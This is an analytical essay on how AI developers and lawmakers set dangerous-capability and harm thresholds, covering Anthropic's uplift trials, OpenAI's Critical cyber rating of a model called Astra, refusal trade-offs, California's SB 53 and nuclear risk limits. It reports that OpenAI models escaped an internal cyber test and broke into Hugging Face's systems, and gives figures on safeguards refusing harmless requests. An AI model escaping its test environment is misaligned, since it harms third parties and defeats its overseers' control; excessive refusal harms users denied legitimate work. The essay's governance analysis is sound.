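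Although 2.53 is below 2.8, Anthropic said it was "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and it added them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, under the company's policy at the time, a model needed stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70, kept the weaker safeguards. So as far as this trial affected the decision, the cutoff for stronger safeguards was somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53, lower than either figure Anthropic had named. The company also relied on other tests.

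Anthropic said it used a similar uplift threshold for these written plans as for real scenarios "to be conservative", because a plan on paper is a much weaker test than an actual attempt. Anthropic meant that it was reluctant to declare a model safe, whereas Hong and colleagues used the same word for a correction that would have made them more reluctant to report that a model helps. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone which error an evaluator is trying to avoid.

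The two trials suggest that success in written planning may overstate success in the laboratory, since uplift was about 2.5 in Anthropic's planning trial and 1.4 in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic measured average marks for a plan while Hong and colleagues measured how many people succeeded at a task, and their participants used a mixture of models. The whole 95 per cent interval from the laboratory trial would be acceptable by Anthropic's 2.8 standard.

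### Pass marks on other tests

Most of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 involved no human participants, but they also needed thresholds. In one, the model answered 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic would have been concerned if it had matched or beaten experts on more than 80 per cent of them. It beat them on 17, just over half. A company more worried about missing a dangerous capability could have set the threshold at half and reached the opposite conclusion.

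Anthropic set two cutoffs for a set of harder virology tasks. A score below 50 per cent counted as evidence that the model was below the threshold, a score above 80 per cent as evidence that it had crossed it, and anything in between called for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one task and 72 per cent on the other. Two cutoffs are better than one because they let evaluators admit that a result is unclear, but the distance between them still determines how often evaluators will reach each verdict.

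Models sometimes passed a mark without Anthropic strengthening their safeguards. On a virology exam that included images, the mark was 22.1 per cent, the average score of human experts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it, yet Anthropic decided that the model did not need the stronger safeguards. This may well have been the right decision, since answering exam questions is different from helping someone make a weapon. But it means readers can't tell from a published pass mark alone how much ability Anthropic will tolerate.

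Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticised an earlier version of Anthropic's policy for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. She gave the example of the number of deaths that makes an event catastrophic, and warned that a company could argue for a higher number to avoid stricter rules. The same concern applies to an uplift threshold of 2.8. The Opus 4 case is not evidence of manipulation, since Anthropic added safeguards at an uplift below its own figure, but outsiders could not check whether that figure was reasonable.

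### Evidence since the laboratory trial

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, also compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, but on computer-based ("in silico") biology tasks. It used several models and several sets of tasks. According to *LLM novice uplift*, a summary by Scale Labs, one of the organisations involved, the novices with AI consistently did better than those without, and outperformed trained experts on several sets of tasks.

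This is a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues found, but both results may be correct. A novice can copy a good answer from a screen into an answer box, but in a laboratory she still has to keep the cells alive herself. An evaluator who wants to avoid missing real uplift could treat the computer tasks as a warning of what novices may soon do in a laboratory. Another could dismiss them until someone demonstrates the effect there. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters, because some experts thought others exaggerated its importance as a barrier.

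No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, for example, also measured plans and expert opinions. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. A developer that waits this long for evidence must decide in the meantime whether to release its model with extra safeguards, release it without them, or delay the release.

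### Would better data remove the choice?

These disagreements arise partly because the data are poor. Suppose researchers collected ten times as much data, with more tasks as well as more people, and the central estimate stayed the same. The 95 per cent interval would shrink to about 1.14 to 1.70. The probability of some uplift would rise above 99.9 per cent, and the probability of a doubling would fall to about 1 in 5,000. Two developers who agreed that a doubling was the danger point would then almost certainly reach the same verdict, even if one thought a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thought they were equally bad.

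With better data, a developer who considers any uplift dangerous would be almost sure that the model had crossed the threshold, while one who set the threshold at a doubling would be almost sure that it had not. They would agree on how much the model helps but disagree more than before about whether it had crossed the threshold.

A larger trial could answer other useful questions, such as which tasks AI helps with and whether training people to use it makes a difference. One commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the trial, suggests also recruiting people with doctorates or several years of postdoctoral work. The results would then be relevant to the expert thresholds as well.

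Before planning a larger trial, researchers also have to decide how small an effect is worth detecting. If 6.6 per cent of people complete the core tasks without AI, a trial needs about 350 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It needs about 1,800 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase. The formula behind these figures gives 72 for the original plan, close to the 75 that Hong and colleagues calculated. Choosing the smaller trial therefore means accepting a high chance of missing a 1.4-fold increase.

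The size of uplift that matters depends on things that no trial of novices measures. Let *E* be the expected number of deaths a year from novices' attacks without the model. An uplift of *u* adds (*u* − 1) × *E* deaths. Let *C* be the cost of the safeguards, such as delays to medical research, expressed as the number of deaths a year that would be equally bad. If the safeguards would prevent all the added deaths, they are worth having when

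$$u > 1 + \frac{C}{E}$$

If *E* is 50, the starting point in the invented example of ten small releases, someone who considers the safeguards as bad as 20 deaths a year should add them once the uplift exceeds 1.4. The threshold rises to 2.8 if they consider the safeguards as bad as 90 deaths a year, and to 5 if they consider them as bad as 200. Anthropic's two figures could therefore be reasonable for some values of *E* and *C*, but it published neither value. Better intelligence about attackers would help to estimate *E*, and economists could estimate how much research the safeguards would delay, but someone would still have to decide how many deaths would be as bad as that delay.

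## GPT-6 Astra: acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed OpenAI that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

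- "without human intervention", it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" that work against "many hardened real-world critical systems";
- it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a user supplies only a general goal.

A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened system has extra protections against attack. OpenAI does not name a class of attacker in this threshold, because the model would do the work itself.

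### From the warning to the release

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It had reason to be cautious after an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke out of an internal cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (described in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

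In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for success. The two-week pause covered its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released Astra, calling it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

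### The evidence for the September verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evidence from automated tests, OpenAI's own experts and Irregular, an outside security company. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had learned about some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent ones. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had reported.

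OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it broke into the public version after another 12 hours. Astra also got from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

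Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The case could therefore still be called unproven on 1 September. The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's expert tests covered two. Asking Astra to adapt the browser attack was also arguably a human intervention. OpenAI's reading is more sensible, since a model that can defeat two such well-defended products can probably defeat others. But some doubt remained, and OpenAI had to decide how much to accept.

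### Two burdens of proof

There was much more doubt on 7 August, so the verdict depended on the burden of proof. One company might treat a model as safe until it is 95 per cent sure that the model is dangerous, while another might treat it as dangerous until 95 per cent sure that it is safe.

| Probability that the model is above the threshold | Safe until shown dangerous | Dangerous until shown safe |
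|---|---|---|
| 2% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 30% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 70% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 97% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The companies disagree about every model with a probability between 5 and 95 per cent of having the dangerous capability. As with Audi's rule of 0.99, the same standard of proof implies opposite weightings of the two errors. The first company treats a miss as one-nineteenth as bad as a false alarm, and the second treats it as 19 times as bad.

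OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard is like the second company's, but OpenAI did not say how unlikely a danger must be before it counts as ruled out. OpenAI can't have required complete certainty, because no test provides it and every model would therefore be Critical. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models at High, the level below Critical.

The burden of proof also affects a developer's incentive to test its models well. If a model counts as safe until someone shows otherwise, a developer that tests badly, or not at all, can release it without extra safeguards. If the model counts as dangerous until shown safe, that developer has to keep the safeguards, so it has a reason to test well. This is a strong argument for the cautious standard when developers run the tests themselves.

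Temporary restrictions are also easier to justify than permanent ones. Suppose that failing to restrict a dangerous model is nine times as bad as permanently restricting a harmless one. Restriction is then justified once the probability of danger exceeds 10 per cent. If a pause of a few weeks is only a tenth as bad as a permanent restriction, a miss is 90 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, and the cut-off falls to about 1 per cent. This assumes that a miss would do as much damage during those weeks as it would later, which is plausible for some cyber risks because a company can't take back a stolen model or an attack that has already spread.

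OpenAI adopted a similar rule for individual alarms during training. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

### Earlier precautions, and a different rule for biology

OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken precautions before while unsure whether a model had a dangerous capability. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biology. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

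In those two cases, the companies released the models with safeguards and left open whether they had the dangerous capability. With Astra, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a positive finding within four weeks. The precaution also took effect earlier, because OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

OpenAI did not apply the same burden of proof to all of Astra's abilities. For biology, it resolved doubt in favour of safeguards. It treated Astra as High as a precaution after the model passed the mark on three of four tests, one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, as it did for GPT-Rosalind-6.

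For the Critical level in biology, which concerns experts developing new threats, OpenAI ran four other tests. Astra fell short on all of them, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But it cautioned that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score does not rule out the ability. The pass marks were also preliminary, and OpenAI acknowledged that three were difficult to set. The conclusion may well be correct, since Astra missed most of the marks by a wide margin. Still, OpenAI did not act on the gravest biological risk because its tests had not shown that the danger existed, even though it had acted on cyber risk because it couldn't rule the danger out.

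### Who pays for a miss

OpenAI planned its safeguards around three kinds of catastrophe: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system, causing billions of dollars in losses. Most victims would have had no say in how OpenAI classified its models, and many would never have used one.

The Hugging Face breach was a smaller example of the same problem, in which OpenAI's mistake harmed another company's systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI learned of the hack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

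The burden of a false alarm in August would have fallen mainly on OpenAI itself. The company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. After the release, much of the burden passed to users.

### Who pays for a false alarm

By September OpenAI had good evidence that its warning about Astra was not a false alarm. But legitimate users lose the same work whether the warning is right or wrong, although the public gets some protection if it is right.

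SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured both sides of this trade in a test of biology requests:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the safeguarded model refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests that it refused | 1% | 4.7% |

Suppose that one biology request in a thousand is harmful and that these rates hold in ordinary use. Out of a million requests, Astra would refuse 167 more harmful ones than Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones, which is roughly 220 additional harmless requests refused for each additional harmful one. The true ratio could be very different, because test questions are often harder to classify than everyday ones. Even if OpenAI knew the exact ratio, it would still have to judge how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse in order to refuse one more harmful one.

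OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and also avoids more unnecessary refusals. In OpenAI's own biology test, however, unnecessary refusals rose from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. Both findings can be true because the overview covers many subjects besides biology, so results can improve on average across all users while getting worse for biologists.

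Security work has the same problem. OpenAI warned that its checks might stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that people using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review a flagged action. For developers who access the model through their own software, the task stops.

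In *Cybersecurity checks*, its guidance for developers, OpenAI expects the checks on its High and Critical models to affect only a small portion of traffic. That portion could still include much of security researchers' work. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* similarly reports that the model's filters blocked harmless requests from developers and researchers, though complaints can't show how often this happened.

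Refusing to help a defender can also leave other people exposed. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used this later model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. If a model's safeguards stop a defender from finding such flaws, the browser's users remain at risk for longer. OpenAI argues that AI gives defenders only a brief advantage over attackers, which would make delays more harmful. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells these tools.

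### Access for trusted users

OpenAI reduces these drawbacks mainly by relaxing the safeguards for people it has vetted. Its Daybreak Blue scheme does this for defensive security work. Defenders often write a small sample attack to confirm that a flaw is real before they fix it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent.

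The scheme lets OpenAI apply different standards to different people. Without it, OpenAI would have to be as suspicious of a hospital's security team as of an anonymous stranger. But defenders now have to prove they are trustworthy before they can do the work. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals have to verify their identity.

OpenAI is also restricting access in countries it considers high-risk. A volunteer there who maintains widely used free software may be unable to get access, however honest she is, and that would also leave people in other countries who rely on her software worse off. Vetting can also let in the wrong person, if an attacker takes over a trusted account. OpenAI includes this danger in its threat model and requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on stronger account security.

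### Is a threshold only a trigger?

Defenders of capability thresholds can object that a threshold does not set the level of acceptable risk. On this view, "Critical" means that the company must act, and the company makes a separate decision later about what is safe enough.

After a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and recommends whether to release the model. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, took a different approach. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises it as limiting development or release according to a model's level of risk.

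OpenAI's release decisions also support the objection. It released Astra broadly two days after rating it Critical in September. In November it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical too, but released that model only to a small group of vetted customers. Both models had the same rating, so the rating can't have determined who got access.

But the judgment about acceptable risk has moved to a later step, where it is harder to examine. OpenAI's test for release is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber requests designed to trick models into helping, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI has further layers of protection for requests that get past the model, and four private testing organisations found no serious way around the safeguards. This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards are strong, but OpenAI did not say how much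 weaker they could have been and still been sufficient. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar criticism of the 2025 version, whose sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure the company must be that they work.

The objection also leaves out models that stay below the threshold. If a company requires some safeguards only at Critical, it accepts the risk of developing High models without them. GPT-5.6 Sol was a High model, so the framework's requirement for safeguards during development did not apply to it, and Fortune reports that Sol was involved in the Hugging Face breach. Afterwards, OpenAI required monitoring for any training or testing that gave tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. The change partly corrected a factual mistake about what OpenAI's models could do, but OpenAI also had to decide that the remaining risk from High models justified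 the monitoring.

OpenAI has since begun to rely less on thresholds as triggers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before each new stage of a model's development and release, and had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards.

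Under such a system, a developer has to argue from the start that its model is safe, not only after a test indicates danger. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model and profits from it. Reviewers still need to know how much risk is too much, and OpenAI has not published a figure.

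## Fifty deaths or a billion dollars: harm thresholds in law

OpenAI has not specified an acceptable level of risk, but California law does define how much harm counts as catastrophic. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

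### What California counts as a catastrophe

The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of these outcomes in a single incident:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.

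The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

This wording settles some of the choices that companies make in their own thresholds. The law does not count the risk from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models). A developer can therefore excuse its model's answer by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. The law also treats human attackers differently depending on the weapon. It counts expert help with a pathogen, whatever the skill of the person who gets it. For cyber theft, the definition would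 cover a model that stole $2 billion by itself, but it seems not to cover a gang that directed the model through the same theft step by step.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what developers have to disclose. The law does not forbid them to release a model that poses such a risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their thresholds and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

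The law sets a much lower threshold for reporting incidents. If a developer loses control of a model, or someone steals its weights, the event counts as a critical safety incident if even one person is injured as a result. The developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

### Where the numbers came from

The bill had different numbers two months before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the earlier version:

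| | Bill in July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| What counts as one event | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts the attack or assists in it | The model conducts it without meaningful human oversight |
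| If a developer releases a model despite a catastrophic risk | It must publish its reasoning | It must publish a summary of its risk assessment |

Lawmakers widened the definition by lowering the number of people from 100 to 50, but narrowed it in other ways. The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the main changes lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents but does not include the lower number.

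The committee explained why it chose these kinds of harm. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended that lawmakers consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that each kind of conduct in the definition used to require expert knowledge, so a model that made it possible without an expert would add a new risk. This argument gives a reason to worry about weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't support setting the threshold at 50 people in particular.

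The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) also gives the numbers without explaining them. Lawmakers may have had reasons that neither analysis records. But they made the decision in public, and the Assembly passed the bill with the new numbers by 45 votes to 7. Outsiders can't tell how much harm most companies had in mind when they set their thresholds. With SB 53, anyone can see the amount and which elected body chose it, but can't judge whether the choice was good, because the analyses give no argument for it.

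The law also has no procedure for revisiting the choice. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but it does not have to review the harm numbers. If inflation runs at 3 per cent a year, the $1 billion property threshold will fall by about a quarter in real terms over ten years without a vote, while the number of people stays at 50.

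### Do the numbers put a price on life?

Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million a person. With the 100 people of the July version, the figure is $10 million.

US agencies use a similar figure when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In recent years they have generally valued each prevented death at about $10 million to $14 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, $1 billion in damage is equivalent to about 77 deaths, so California's threshold of 50 deaths is somewhat stricter than its threshold for property damage.

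But the law never adds the two kinds of harm together, so it does not strictly put a price on life. Suppose an incident kills 30 people and destroys $600 million of property. At $20 million a death, the total loss would be $1.2 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold. The incident still does not count under SB 53, because neither the deaths nor the damage reaches its own threshold. A price would also apply to one death or to 5,000, and the law does not specify how much damage would be as bad as either. Lawmakers could have picked each number separately, as the point at which an event seemed large enough to need special rules.

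The $20 million is not a figure per death either, because an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the definition. Both committees' staff sometimes leave out injuries and shorten the definition to "50 deaths".

The ratio is still informative. Lawmakers halved the number of people and left the damage at $1 billion, which doubled the weight of people relative to property, whether or not anyone intended that.

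### Definitions at OpenAI and in New York

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If these phrases mean 1,000 people and $100 billion, the ratio is $100 million per person, five times California's.

The difference in scale matters more. An incident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not severe harm by OpenAI's definition. A company that set its capability thresholds only for the larger harm might overlook a model that could help someone kill hundreds of people but not thousands. The gap may be small for biological weapons, since a model that can help cause a small outbreak may also be able to help cause a large one. It is probably larger for a cyberattack on a single hospital network or chemical plant.

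New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The committee's September analysis finds that SB 53 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed define the relevant risks in similar ways. But the original New York bill had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones, whereas California's maximum is $1 million. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

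The size of the fine affects how much the definition matters in practice. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, California's threshold for a large developer. A company could accept the state's definition of a catastrophe and still find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay a model.

### Harms that the definition leaves out

SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so it can cover one model and miss a deadlier one. Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, while another contributes to 20 separate incidents a year, each killing 10 people. The first causes 0.6 expected deaths a year and the second causes 200, but only the first poses a catastrophic risk under the law. The July wording might have let the state add up the incidents if they belonged to one scheme.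 Neither version would have covered harm like that from dioxin, which may cause cancers one at a time over decades.

Courts and regulators can respond to small incidents as they occur, and a developer can correct its model after the first few, but they would not have the same chance to learn from a pandemic. This is a reason for special rules for sudden disasters, but it does not show that smaller incidents matter less in total.

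The definition also excludes most diffuse harms. The committee's September analysis discusses election deepfakes, biased systems and job losses, none of which is a catastrophic risk under the bill. Raman and colleagues object to company frameworks for the same omission.

The law also makes no distinction based on who is harmed. Because it measures damage in dollars, reaching the threshold would take the destruction of more than 2,000 homes worth $500,000 each, or more than 20,000 homes worth $50,000 each. Some other safety rules give particular groups extra protection. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

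The most important omission is probability. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the law does not specify whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths is material, or a 1 in a million chance. California made a public value judgment about how much harm is too much, but left developers to decide how likely that harm has to be when they assess their models. Two developers could therefore publish opposite conclusions about the same estimate.

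### Nuclear limits include a probability

British nuclear regulators specify both a harm and its probability. For each plant, they set limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year for the death of a member of the public.

For risks between two such limits, many industries require operators to reduce the risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which in practice means adding safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Operators can therefore cite cost to justify a risk in the middle range, but never one above the upper limit. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that this rule is vague and can stifle innovation.

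People can disagree about a risk limit even when it is stated as a probability. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that different countries set for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British rule for transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. A Swiss rule for tunnels and fixed installations sets the limit at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The activities and their benefits differ, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Because both rules state their limits explicitly, critics in either country know which number to dispute.

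A numerical limit can also show how much worse its authors consider one large disaster than several small ones. For an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, the Dutch nuclear limit on the yearly probability is

$$P_{\max} = \frac{10^{-5}}{N^2}$$

The table compares it with a rule that starts at the same point but considers only expected deaths:

| Deaths in the accident | Dutch limit | Limit if only expected deaths mattered |
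|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |

Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the Dutch limit becomes a hundred times stricter, so the expected deaths it allows fall by a factor of ten. People who compare attacks by novices with rarer but deadlier attacks by well-resourced groups must also decide whether deaths should count for more when they happen in one large event. Someone who thinks that five attacks with 10,000 deaths each are as bad as one with 50,000 would remove the square from the formula. SB 53 puts an incident with 51 deaths and one with five million in the same category of catastrophe.

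### Setting the risk first

Koessler and colleagues propose agreeing on an acceptable risk and deriving capability thresholds from it, which would bring AI closer to this practice. Evaluators could still test what a model can do without estimating the risk again for every release.

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills more than 50 people. Call this limit *R*, and let *N* now be the number of attacks that novices attempt in a year. If these numbers are small and the model does not change *N*, the most it may add to a novice's chance of success is approximately

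$$\Delta P_{\max} = \frac{R}{N}$$

If novices make one attempt every ten years, *N* is 0.1 and the model may add at most 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. The developer would need safeguards for any model that added more than that.

The main advantage is that the value judgment becomes visible. People who find the threshold too lenient can say whether they object to *R*, which is a decision about what the public should have to accept, or to *N*, which is an estimate about attackers. The regulator can also see whether a company has tolerated more risk from biological threats than from cyber threats. A company that has committed to a limit before testing can't easily decide afterwards that a worrying result was acceptable.

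The main objection is that nobody knows *N*. If *N* could be anywhere from one attempt a century to one a year, the permitted increase could be anywhere from 1 percentage point to a hundredth of one. The regulator would have stated its values exactly, but its capability threshold might still be a hundred times too strict or too lenient. Measuring the model would also be difficult. The laboratory trial of 153 novices would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so a trial of that size could not detect an increase of a tenth of a percentage point.

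Uncertainty also lets companies choose convenient estimates. In the example, a developer that wanted to release a model would only have to argue that attacks are rare. Koessler and colleagues accept that a risk limit creates an incentive to produce low figures, which then gain "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no assessor estimates the total risk.

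For these reasons, they want risk limits to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company could keep a threshold that seemed too lenient if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate, or if the capability brought large benefits. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that a limit was supposed to remove.

Someone would also have to choose *R*. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. The maritime industry tried to derive its own from the benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific discoveries. Regulators could consult the public, as US nuclear regulators did. Agreeing on the value of a life or on how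 cautious to be would still be hard, but companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

### Progress since 2024

Researchers have since built some of the models that this proposal needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes two approaches. One breaks an attack into steps and uses historical data to estimate the danger without AI. Experts then judge how far a model with a given test score would change each step, and a simulation turns their answers into a range for the yearly damage. The other links attackers' abilities, defences and other causes in a network of probabilities, which analysts can update as evidence arrives. This network is meant to estimate how likely an AI-enabled cyberattack is to cross a limit that regulators have set.

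This is real progress, since companies in 2024 rarely asked how likely a harm was. But Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods are best, even though the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to use the "state of the art". Most current models also assume that the uncertain quantities are independent, which is rarely justified and can greatly change the result. In the earlier example, an attack with five even-odds steps succeeds about 3 per cent of the time if the steps are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if the same skill decides all five.

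To estimate what AI adds, analysts need to know how often attacks would succeed without it. That rate may become harder to observe as attackers adopt AI in ways that leave no trace. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to rely on trials with recruited participants to compare attacks with and without AI.

They also present SB 53 as part of a shift towards limits based on measurable risk. The law states the harm in people and dollars, but it does not yet put a number on the probability. With better risk models, a developer could estimate that its product adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of 51 deaths, but it would still have to decide whether that risk is material under California law.

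## The proposed perplexity limit: a metric from science, a limit from society

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Most capability thresholds concern one dangerous ability, such as hacking, whereas a perplexity limit would apply to a model's general intelligence. Eight days later, OpenAI said that how far AI should exceed people is a question "that society must answer". Together, the statements suggest that scientists would supply the measure and society would decide where to stop. US regulators tried a similar division for toxic chemicals and found that the scientific work involved many policy choices.

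### How perplexity works

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. To test the model, researchers take a text that they left out of its training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

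Perplexity itself is *e* raised to this power. Here are two invented models and a text of four tokens:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of token 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of token 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Probability of token 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of token 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Perplexity | 2.8 | 2.4 |

On average, Model A is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Model B predicts better, so its score is lower. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

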